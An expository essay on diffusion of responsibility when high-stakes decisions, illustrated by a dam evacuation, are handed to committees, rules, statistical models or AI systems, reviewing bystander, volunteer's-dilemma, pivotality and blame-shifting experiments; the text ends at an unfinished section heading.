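# Diffusion of responsibility when high-stakes decisions are delegated to groups, procedures or models

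## Handing a decision to a group, a rule or a model

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when several people or systems contribute to an outcome and each person feels less responsible for it or is harder to hold responsible. Psychologists have studied it mostly in emergencies, where each bystander may leave it to someone else to call for help. It can also occur in organisations, where a minister, hospital director or military commander can hand a decision with lives at stake to a committee, a written procedure, a statistical model or an AI system. "Delegate" here means whatever receives the decision, whether or not it is a person. Whether all these handovers pose the same problem matters in practice, because a safeguard that works for a committee may do nothing for a model.

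### One dam, four delegates

Suppose a storm has damaged an earth dam above a town of 8,000 people. One county official has the legal power to order an evacuation, and she has until midnight to use it. If the dam fails while people are in bed, hundreds may die. But an evacuation would put hospital patients out in the rain, cause accidents on the only road and make residents slower to leave next time. If she decides alone, she listens to the engineers, makes the choice, can reverse it until the last minute and answers for the result, but delegating the decision splits up these jobs.

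She might convene a committee of a dam engineer, a hydrologist, the police chief, the hospital's director and the mayor. Each member has information that the others lack, and they decide by majority vote. Once she has promised to follow the vote, the result stands unless the committee votes again or she breaks her promise. An inquiry can later summon her and all five members, but each member can truthfully reply that they cast one vote.

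She might instead open the county's emergency plan, which requires evacuation when the reservoir reaches 212 metres. Tonight the level is 211.6 metres, according to a technician's reading of one gauge. The engineers who drafted the plan nine years ago chose when to evacuate, and two of them have since retired. The plan does not specify whether she may order people out below 212 metres. If the dam fails, she and the technician will say they followed the plan, and the drafters will say they could not have foreseen this storm.

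A third possibility is a statistical model that consultants have fitted to records of past dam failures. From the water level, the rainfall, the seepage and the dam's age, it estimates a 3 per cent chance of failure before morning. Someone still has to set the probability at which people are evacuated, and if the county adopted the cut-off the consultants recommended, the consultants have in effect made the decision. The official can still overrule the result. At the inquiry she can blame the consultants, and they can reply that they only supplied an estimate and the decision was hers.

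Lastly, the county may have bought an AI system that processes sensor readings, forecasts and inspection reports, drafts an evacuation order and sends it to every phone in the valley unless a human reviewer cancels it within ten minutes. Some of the information behind the decision lies in training data that nobody at the county has seen. The system computes the choice under settings that the developer and the county picked. The reviewer can cancel an order, but nobody is assigned to step in if the system doesn't draft one. The developer, the county, the official and the reviewer could each be held responsible for the outcome, and philosophers disagree about whether the system itself ever could be.

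### Why people delegate

The official has respectable reasons for choosing any of the four. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) describes rational people as trying to limit the combined burden of reaching decisions and getting them wrong. A second-order decision is the choice of a strategy that spares people some ordinary decisions, such as adopting a rule or delegating to someone else. A rule takes a lot of thought in advance and little when the decision comes, while delegating to other people takes little in advance and leaves the thinking to them. The dam threshold was worked out nine years ago, whereas the committee has to do its thinking tonight. Most of the work behind the statistical model and the AI system was also done before the storm, though the AI system can take in tonight's inspection report.

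The most obvious reason to delegate is expertise, because the hydrologist knows more about reservoirs than the official does. The threshold and the two computer systems are also faster than a committee that still has to meet. Consistency and fairness tend to go together. With one threshold for every dam in the county, the poor valley gets the same warning as the rich one, and residents who know the number can plan around it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that the need to plan can justify a rule even if case-by-case decisions would be correct and took no effort.

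People may also hand over a decision that they would have made correctly because they do not want to be responsible for it. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist, defended an independent judiciary on the ground that a monarch could point to the judges when a necessary decision was unpopular. An official who convenes a committee may want a hydrologist's knowledge, or she may want five other people to share responsibility for the order, and an outsider would have trouble telling which.

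### Misses, false alarms and pivotal votes

The decision about the dam can go wrong in two ways: people stay and the dam fails (a miss), or they evacuate and it holds (a false alarm). Whoever sets the threshold for evacuation trades one error against the other. Let *p* be the chance that the dam fails, *M* the harm of a miss and *F* the harm of a false alarm. The expected harm is *pM* if people stay and (1 − *p*)*F* if they leave, so evacuation is the better choice when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the model's estimate of 3 per cent means that people should leave. If a miss is only 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5 per cent, and the same estimate means that they should stay. A person has to judge how much worse a miss is, because records of past dam failures cannot settle it. When the decision is delegated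 to a threshold or an AI system, it may be hard to find out who made that judgement.

A rule produces both false alarms and misses. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit write that rules are typically overinclusive and underinclusive relative to the reasons behind them. A rule that triggers at 212 metres gives a false alarm if the dam is sound, and it misses a crack that opens at 211.6. The county could soften the rule into a presumption, which officials follow unless they have a strong enough reason to depart from it. But somebody would then have to judge those reasons on the night, and the rule was meant to make that unnecessary.

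The committee's balance of errors depends partly on its decision rule, which combines individual inputs into one outcome. Requiring a unanimous vote to evacuate makes misses more likely, because a single doubter can block the evacuation. If any one vote is enough, a single frightened member can trigger an evacuation, so false alarms become more likely.

The decision rule also affects how often a member is pivotal. A person is pivotal when changing their own choice would change the outcome, given what the others do. The other four members can vote in sixteen ways. Under majority rule, the fifth member is pivotal in the six cases where the others split two-two. If leaving requires a unanimous vote, the fifth member is pivotal in only one case, when all four others vote to leave. If a single vote is enough to leave, the fifth member is again pivotal in only one case, when all four others vote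 to stay. On paper, the AI system's human reviewer is pivotal every time the system drafts an order, because the reviewer's choice alone determines whether it goes out.

### What "responsible" can mean

After a disaster, the question "who was responsible?" can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with the story of a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his duty, and for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. Doctors judged him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and a court then found him criminally responsible. He always held the winter storms responsible, using the word in its causal sense, which can apply even to weather.

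Four senses of responsibility matter most for delegated decisions, and the first is causal. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose all five committee members vote to stay and the dam fails. No member's vote was pivotal, since four votes would have carried the motion. But any three votes suffice, and each vote is a necessary part of any set of three that includes it, so by this test every member was a cause.

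Responsibility can also mean having a duty beforehand. The technician must read the gauge correctly whether or not anything goes wrong. Being blameworthy afterwards takes more than causing harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, require that the person chose autonomously, that their conduct was a causal factor and that they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. The remaining sense is accountability, which Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A hearing that could lead to the official's dismissal meets this definition, but a press release about the dam does not.

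The four delegates differ sharply in the responsibility they can bear. Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot bear duties, legal liability or moral blame, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. An institution can bear all of these because it is a legal person and its members act voluntarily. On that view, a court can find the county or the developer liable but never the system, and the same presumably holds for a threshold or a statistical model. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, starts from the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, which he treats as more basic than blame. Committee members have that ability, but an official who can reply only that the gauge read 211.6 has not accounted for her own part in the decision.

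People's sense of responsibility may match none of this. Each of the five members may feel only a fifth of the burden, much as bystanders in experiments are slower to help when others are present, but an inquiry has no reason to divide responsibility by five. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* gives the example of two assassins who independently shoot the mayor, when either bullet would have killed her. Each is fully responsible, yet people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed sum, so finding one culprit makes the others seem less responsible. Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are exposed to punishment but have no discretion. A reviewer with ten minutes and no engineering training is close to that position.

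### The problem of many hands

The modern debate goes back to *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), in which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, so it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole body collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. Blaming the person at the top can mean punishing someone who could not have prevented the outcome, and blaming everyone treats the engineer who hid a seepage report like the colleague who never saw it. He proposed asking, for each person separately, whether they contributed causally to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

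Responsibility then depends largely on whether people's excuses hold. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it freed one person, it would also free each possible substitute, and no one would be responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. It does not excuse the official if she should have known that gauges can stick, even if she did not foresee that this particular one would. People who say "I had no choice" usually did have choices, but all of them were unpleasant.

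Thompson concedes that even after this method has given everyone a fair share of blame, the harm may be far larger than all the individual faults together. He proposes making named people responsible in advance for an organisation's structure. For the dam, someone's job would include asking every year whether 212 metres is still the right number.

Later writers use the term "problem of many hands" more narrowly. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart and their co-authors reserve it for cases in which a collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its individual members is, which is close to what other philosophers call a responsibility void. Thompson's broader concern includes cases in which many people are guilty and there is no easy way to sort them. *Responsibility Gap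 and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes the two conditions. In practice, having more people to blame often produces a "circle of blame" rather than more accountability.

### Whether the likeness is real

The claim under test is that all four delegates create the same risks: people try less hard because their own part seems small, blame moves elsewhere, warnings get lost and checks fail together. If the claim is true, the official who gives up the decision about the dam exposes the town to these risks whichever delegate she picks.

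The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that firms, courts and states are themselves goal-directed agents. He even calls them a special case of artificial intelligence, with people rather than electronics as the hardware. Both groups and AI systems can do harm for which the humans involved are not fully responsible. In both cases, those humans bear some responsibility through enacting a decision, authorising it or designing the system behind it. With an AI system at a dam, for example, the reviewer enacts the decision, the official authorises it and the developer designs the system.

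The rival view is that the likeness is superficial. Committee members can go and inspect the crack, refuse to vote, resign or testify. List himself grants that people constitute a group, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist and run. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* argues from this difference that, because no one may assume that an AI system is a moral agent, a bureaucracy must assign all responsibility for its results to human beings who have real discretion. *No One to Blame* (2026) falls between the two views. Its framework includes the dilution of accountability across roles and teams, which is familiar in bureaucracies, and adds a mechanism particular to AI agents. Models train on other models, agents start sub-agents and users' feedback changes the system, so the chain of accountability never settles. Committees also appoint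 subcommittees, but more slowly and in smaller numbers.

List thinks that AI systems, like corporations, might under certain conditions bear responsibility themselves. One can accept the likeness and reject this conclusion, and he cites Hakli and Mäkelä as arguing that neither robots nor collectives can bear responsibility. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

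This dispute is mostly about agents, but two of the four delegates, the threshold and the statistical model, are not agents. List's definition requires something like beliefs and goals, and a capacity to act on them. A threshold in an emergency plan has none of these, and he classes simpler computer systems as advanced tools. Even if his parallel between the committee and the AI system is sound, it doesn't cover the other two. A structure of risk common to all four cannot depend on the delegate having beliefs or goals. It would have to lie in the people around the delegate, in what the official stops checking once she has handed over the decision and whether the engineer who sees the crack still knows whom to call.

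## Acting when one's own choice may not decide the outcome

An engineer who sees a crack in a dam may know whom to call and still not call because four colleagues have seen it too. Darley and Latané tested this kind of hesitation in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) by staging a medical emergency. They wanted to explain a newspaper report that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. Researchers have since questioned that report, but the experiment does not depend on it.

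### A seizure over the intercom

In Darley and Latané's experiment, each student sat alone in a small room and talked about college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask what anyone else was doing. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

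| Bystanders, including the student | Students who reported before the fit ended | Time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would report before the fit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The right-hand column is calculated with a formula that Darley and Latané give in a footnote. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *P*, someone helps with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. By the end of the seizure, the advantage of having more bystanders was almost exactly cancelled because each was less likely to help. But help came later in the larger groups. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, the victim's chance of help was about 50 per cent with one bystander and zero with five. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), so the close match between the figures in the column is partly luck.

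Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why bystanders hold back: they share the responsibility, they share any blame, and each can suppose that somebody has already gone for help. Indifference is a poor explanation, because many of the students who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said afterwards that the other listeners had not affected their behaviour, but the results contradict this. Committee members who are asked whether they rely on one another to act may also sincerely but mistakenly say no.

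*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a later meta-analysis, pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation looked dangerous or a perpetrator was present, perhaps because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster. If so, people should hesitate more over a slow seep at the foot of a dam than over a visible breach.

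For a victim, whether anyone helps matters more than whether a particular bystander does. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of help by 1.1. The average clip showed about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did not step in. These bystanders could see one another, unlike the students in their rooms, and the coders counted a calming gesture as an intervention. The footage also cannot show what each person would have done alone.

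### The volunteer's dilemma

The chance that someone helps can therefore rise with group size even as each person becomes less likely to help, provided the individual probability falls slowly enough. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of *N* people receives a benefit *U* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. The dam committee would be in this position if any one member could trigger an evacuation and whoever did so had to face the angry residents.

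Someone who acts ends up with *U* − *K* for certain. Someone who stays passive gets *U* unless all the others stay passive too. If each person stays passive with probability *q*, that is worth *U*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1)) on average. People will mix between acting and waiting only if the two are worth the same:

*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*^(*N* − 1))

Solving for *q* gives (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1)). The probability that all *N* people stay passive is *q*^*N*, or (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

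Suppose the burden of acting is a quarter of its benefit (*K*/*U* = 0.25). A person alone always acts. With two people, each stays passive a quarter of the time, and nobody acts in about 6 per cent of cases. With eight people, each stays passive 82 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in about 21 per cent of cases. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 25 per cent.

More potential helpers can mean less help. For a person to be undecided between acting and waiting, the chance that all the others do nothing must equal *K*/*U*, however many others there are. If *K*/*U* is 25 per cent, increasing the group from two people to eight lowers each person's chance of acting from 75 to 18 per cent.

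This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and everyone in it follows the same strategy. The game has other equilibria in which one particular person acts and the rest do not. If everyone on the dam committee knows that the hydrologist will make the call, she has a reason to make it and the others have none. The discouraging figures apply when people have no way to settle who should act.

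The theory of the volunteer's dilemma predicts that in a larger group, each person is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. Experiments support only the first prediction. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were more likely to produce at least one volunteer. They could account for this by adding random variation to people's choices. Campos-Mercade likewise found in *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* that people in larger groups helped later and less often, yet the person in need got help sooner and more reliably. He explains this by proposing that some people are altruists and others are selfish. On either account, a larger group is more likely to include someone who acts even when the expected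 payoff favors waiting.

The same pattern appears when the help is money. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people were less likely to give when others could give too, but the recipients were still better off.

People do not always volunteer less in larger groups. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of three to about 100 and found that volunteering neither rose nor fell steadily with group size. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people online to rate user comments for hate speech, then offered every team member a bonus of 0.90 euros if at least one of them rated a second batch. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, although about 93 per cent could recall their team's size. At those rates, a team of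 three would have no volunteer about one time in ten, while a team of 30 would almost always have at least one. In a team of 300, about 150 people would volunteer for a job that needed one person.

The purpose of the work seems to have mattered. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the second batch had no use beyond the bonus, team size did affect volunteering. Workers in the main experiment were also more willing to volunteer if they expected a teammate to do so, the opposite of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. People who take an evacuation seriously may behave more like these workers than like players in a laboratory game.

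The more willing people are to act alone, the smaller the share of that willingness they can lose in a group before the group becomes less likely to act than one person. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) examines this comparison for outcomes that need only one person to make a sacrifice. Suppose 95 per cent of engineers would report a crack that they alone had seen. If two engineers see it, they are as likely as one to get it reported only if each still has a 78 per cent chance of reporting it. If only 30 per cent would report it alone, two engineers match that even when each one's chance of reporting falls to 16 per cent, about half of what it was.

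### Ten euros or a mouse

In all these cases one good act is enough, but under some decision rules one bad act causes the harm and preventing it requires everyone to refuse. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) built an experiment around such a rule in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They asked 124 people, mostly students in Bonn, to choose alone whether to receive 10 euros and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or to receive nothing and let it live for about two years. Participants first watched a video of the gassing. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died.

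Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose killing received 10 euros whatever the others did. A single such choice killed all eight mice, so a participant's choice decided the outcome only if the other seven all refused. Refusing was useless if anyone else took the money, whereas in the seizure experiment another person's help would have made the student's help unnecessary.

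Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent chose to kill, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If groups made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred. The mice were killed in all sixteen groups.

The decision rule would have killed nearly all of those mice even if people had behaved no worse in groups than alone. When deciding alone, 54 per cent of people refused. At that rate, the chance that all eight members of a group refuse is 0.54^8, or 0.7 per cent. At the rate Falk and colleagues observed in groups, it is below 0.1 per cent. The evidence that groups change behaviour is the rise of 12.6 percentage points in the share of people who did not refuse, and the deaths of the mice in sixteen groups add almost nothing to it.

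A charity version of the experiment makes that rise more convincing. Participants could keep 10 euros or give it up so that a charity for children with cancer received 15 euros. In groups of eight, the whole donation of 120 euros was lost if even one member kept the money. The share of people who kept it was 39.7 per cent among the 121 who decided alone and 58.3 per cent among the 120 in groups, and every group lost its donation.

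### How much a small chance of mattering excuses

Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a short calculation. Count the value of 10 euros as 1, let *c* be how much the deaths of the mice would trouble a participant on the same scale, and let *p* be the chance, as that participant sees it, of being pivotal. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing is worth 0 if the participant is pivotal, because the mice live, and −*c* otherwise, which averages to −(1 − *p*)*c*. Taking the money is at least as good whenever

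1 − *c* ≥ −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ 1/*p*.

Someone deciding alone is certain to be pivotal (*p* = 1) and takes the money only if the death troubles them no more than losing 10 euros would. A group member who sees a 10 per cent chance of being pivotal takes it even if the deaths trouble them as much as losing 100 euros would. In a group, people with few scruples take the money in any case. This lowers everyone else's chance of being pivotal, so people with slightly stronger scruples take it as well, which lowers the chance further.

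The participants' beliefs fit this account. Falk and colleagues asked each group member how likely it was that the other seven had all refused, and those who gave low figures were much more likely to have chosen killing. The participants probably didn't form these beliefs mainly to excuse choosing the money. Falk and colleagues described the charity experiment to 87 outsiders, who had nothing to excuse, and paid them for accurate estimates. The outsiders' answers were close to the participants'.

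Both sets of participants greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, which was about 0.2 per cent in the charity groups. Learning the truth made people in groups less generous. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again after hearing what had happened to their donation, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. This effect could be stronger in a standing committee, whose members have seen many votes go against them, than in a new one.

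In another version, 240 people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. First movers behaved much like people deciding alone, with 43.3 per cent keeping the money. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, almost everyone who chose later also kept the money. Only two of thirty donations survived. In the second round, 76.7 per cent of first movers kept the money, having learned what later movers were likely to do.

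In the mouse groups, 17.9 per cent of participants who were certain that their choice would change nothing still turned the money down. If everyone in a group had done the same, its mice would have been saved. Falk and colleagues interpret the refusals as a sign of deontological reasoning, which holds that an act can be wrong regardless of its effect on the outcome.

The calculation does not assume a reduced feeling of responsibility. A participant who cares about the mice as much in a group as alone may still take the money, because refusing costs the same 10 euros but has only a small chance of saving any mice. The larger number of mice at stake in a group is a reason to refuse. A participant who believes the chance of being pivotal is one in eight expects taking the money to kill one mouse on average, the same as when deciding alone, and should be more tempted only if they think the chance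 is smaller.

For the same reason, the calculation cannot explain careless approval by the lone reviewer of the dam's AI system, because *p* is 1 for that reviewer and the formula allows no extra leeway. However, a reviewer may believe that somebody further along will catch a mistake, and so underestimate *p*.

### Voting rules and shared guilt

An experiment can test whether people also feel less guilty in a group only if it holds their influence constant. *Moral Transgressions by Groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2020) reports an online experiment that did this with 4,680 people. Groups of three voted on whether to take $1.50 intended for Make-A-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children. If enough members voted yes, all three shared the money equally, including anyone who had voted no.

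When one yes vote was enough, 67 per cent of people voted to take the money. The share rose to 73 per cent when the rule required two votes and 79 per cent when it required all three. These results are compatible with the mouse experiment, where people behaved badly under a rule that let one person do the damage, because the incentives differed. Refusing to kill a mouse always cost 10 euros, but in the charity vote a member could vote no, keep a clear conscience and still collect 50 cents if somebody else voted yes. That opportunity was greatest when one vote was enough and disappeared when the vote had to be unanimous.

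Feess and colleagues removed the opportunity by asking one member of each group how they would vote for every possible number of yes votes from the other two. They then looked only at the answer for the case in which that member's vote would be decisive. The share voting yes was 49 per cent when one vote was enough, 63 per cent under majority rule and 78 per cent under unanimity. All of these voters knew they were pivotal, so weak influence cannot explain the differences, and the cut-off of 1/*p* would predict none.

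Under unanimity, a decisive voter knows that both companions want the money. That voter may then vote for it because the guilt is shared with two willing partners, or to avoid disappointing them. One participant in the study voted to protect the donation while expecting the rest of the group to be upset. To separate these motives, Feess and colleagues replaced the companions' votes with random draws but still told the decisive voter what the companions had wanted.

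When the companions' votes no longer counted, fewer people voted to take the money under unanimity. There was no change when one vote was enough, as one would expect if there had been no guilt to share. Under majority rule, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. People still wanted to agree with others even when the companions' votes didn't count. Under majority rule, support for taking the money was then 22.5 percentage points higher when both companions wanted it than when neither did.

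This gives some reason to think that a committee and a computer relieve people of guilt to different degrees. No participant shared a decision with a threshold or a statistical model, and both differ from a random draw. But if part of the relief comes from having partners who could have said no, an official who follows a gauge reading should feel less relief than one who follows a vote.

Requiring more votes for a harmful act still protected the charity, although it made individuals more willing to vote for the act. If votes were independent and cast at the observed rates, the groups would take the money 96 per cent of the time when one vote was enough, 82 per cent under majority rule and 49 per cent under unanimity. If people had voted yes at the same 67 per cent rate under every rule, the figure under unanimity would have been 30 per cent, so their greater willingness to vote yes removed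 a good part of the rule's protection.

### "Someone else would do it"

Economists call the reasoning in the mouse experiment replacement logic, meaning that a person excuses an act by arguing that others would bring about the same result anyway. Falk and colleagues give examples from outside the laboratory. An official who believes that a colleague will accept a bribe sees little point in refusing it. Doctors who selected prisoners for death at Auschwitz often said that the killing would go on without them. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses, said that the company would simply have replaced him if he had objected. He added that this was no excuse, and compared it to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it.

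Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a stronger claim in 2016, when members of parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He argued that other Western countries would take over the trade with fewer scruples. If that was true, withdrawing would have made matters worse, whereas Fastow's refusal would at worst have changed nothing. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often mere excuses. But one can check them by asking who the replacement would be, how soon they would step in and whether they would do as much harm.

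In the mouse groups, the factual part of the argument was nearly always correct, because a participant who refused could expect to save no mice. Thompson's objection that this excuse would free everyone applies fully here, since each member was powerless only because of the others' choices. The result was poor even by the participants' own standards. Falk and colleagues estimate that the deaths of eight mice troubled the average group member as much as losing about 71 euros, yet none of them received more than 10 euros in exchange. The estimate depends on assumptions about how that distress varies between people, but the gap is wide.

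Firing squads are designed to create this kind of doubt. Several people shoot at once although one bullet would be enough, and some squads also issue a blank cartridge at random. In a squad of five, no single shooter is pivotal even if every rifle holds a live round, because any of the other four bullets could kill. If one rifle holds a blank, there is also a one-in-five chance that a given shooter did not contribute to the death at all. Falk and colleagues think that both features make it easier to take part. This is plausible, but they offer the squad as an example and have no measurements from executions. Shooters who refuse to fire also face punishment, which may explain more of their obedience than the blank does.

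## Shifting blame by delegating

Someone who delegates a decision leaves the act to another person or a machine, whereas each member of a firing squad still has to pull a trigger. Delegating may benefit them in three ways: they may feel less responsible for the result, others may punish them less for it, or they may get something done that they would be ashamed to ask for outright. Experiments on all three have had mixed results, and a person can benefit in one way without benefiting in the others.

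### Four players and twenty points

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured how delegating a decision affects punishment. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, with each point worth three Swiss francs. One student was the "dictator", economists' name for a player who divides money without needing anyone's consent. The dictator could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player and 1 point to each of two receivers. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. The second player earned the same as the dictator under either split and had no special knowledge, so the usual reasons for delegating did not apply.

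One receiver, picked at random, could then pay 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the other players. Receivers who cared only about money would never have paid. Both receivers had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation.

| Who chose the unfair split | Average loss to the dictator | Average loss to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 points | 0.75 points |
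| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 points | 3.96 points |

Delegating reduced the dictator's punishment by about 70 per cent, even though every dictator who delegated could have guaranteed a fair split. The receivers gave this some weight, taking more from a dictator who had delegated than from a second player who had no say.

When receivers had no power to punish, 17 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 56 per cent when receivers could punish. Delegating also gave dictators the highest expected payoff. Four in ten delegates chose the unfair split, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.9 points. A dictator could expect 4.7 points from choosing the unfair split directly and 4.8 from choosing the fair one. In a version with ten rounds, dictators delegated 53 per cent of the time in the first five rounds and 66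 per cent in the last five. Receivers did not punish delegation more as they gained experience.

Delegation did the receivers little harm in this game. With punishment available, 61 per cent of groups ended up with the fair split when the dictator could delegate, and 63 per cent when the dictator could not. Delegation mainly changed who was punished for unfair splits. However, with 36 groups in one condition and 32 in the other, Bartling and Fischbacher could have missed a moderate effect on how often unfair splits happened.

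Six of the 35 dictators delegated even when nobody could punish them, so fear of punishment cannot explain their choice. By delegating, they risked getting 5 points instead of a certain 9. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people feel bad about choosing the unfair split themselves, for example because they feel guilty or have to think of themselves as greedy, and that delegating avoids this.

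### Dividing up responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a way to calculate how responsible each player is for an unfair split. An observer starts with beliefs about how people usually play, which imply a probability of the unfair split at each stage of the game. A player becomes responsible by raising that probability, provided the unfair split then happens. Let Δ*ᵢ* be the amount by which player *i* raised it, with any reduction counted as zero. Then

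responsibility of player *i* = Δ*ᵢ* / (the sum of Δ over all players)

Suppose the observer expects 10 per cent of dictators to choose the unfair split themselves and 50 per cent to delegate, and expects 60 per cent of delegates to choose the unfair split. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 40 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent when the dictator delegates and to 100 per cent when the delegate chooses the unfair split. The dictator added 20 percentage points and the delegate 40, so the dictator bears a third of the responsibility and the delegate two thirds. If the observer expected only 10 per cent of delegates to be unfair, delegating would lower the probability from 15 to 10 per cent, and the delegate would bear all the responsibility.

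On this account, the county official's responsibility for a failure to order a needed evacuation at the dam depends on whom she asks to decide. If the committee is more reluctant to order an evacuation than officials in her position usually are, convening it raises the chance that people are not evacuated, and she shares responsibility for the result.

The responsibility measure accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of how unkind each player's intentions were and 21 per cent for the outcome alone. However, it assigns dictators too little blame. Bartling and Fischbacher asked a separate group of people how they thought the game was usually played. Based on those beliefs, a dictator whose delegate chose the unfair split bore 2 per cent of the responsibility, but receivers gave such dictators a quarter of the two players' combined punishment.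 They may have blamed dictators for giving up the chance to guarantee a fair split, whether or not delegating made an unfair one more likely.

### Delegating to a die

In another version of the game, the dictator could delegate only to a computerised die. All the players knew that it would produce the unfair split 40 per cent of the time, as often as the human delegates had chosen it. This version is the closest to the dam official's position when she hands her decision to something that is not a person.

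Receivers took an average of 2.98 points from dictators whose die roll produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 from those who chose it directly. Using the die therefore reduced punishment by 36 per cent, about half the reduction from delegating to a person. Fewer dictators used the die (39 per cent) than delegated to a person (56 per cent), though this difference could be due to chance.

With a human delegate, the dictator and the second player together lost about 5.0 points when the dictator chose the unfair split and 5.3 when the delegate did, so the punishment moved from the dictator to the delegate. With the die, their combined loss fell from 5.0 points to 3.7, and receivers did not shift the difference to anyone else. Bartling and Fischbacher's formula does not capture this leniency because it leaves chance out. Under the formula, a dictator who made the unfair split more likely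 by rolling a die would bear all the responsibility for it.

A die is an extreme case of an impersonal delegate. Its roll isn't based on any knowledge about the decision, whereas an official who follows a statistical model can argue that the model is based on more dam failures than she has ever seen, which ought to earn her more leniency. But engineers wrote the county's threshold and consultants fitted its model, so angry residents could blame them. An official who reads the gauge before agreeing to follow the threshold also knows which decision it will lead to, whereas the dictators didn't know how the die would land.

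### Intermediaries who could not be fair

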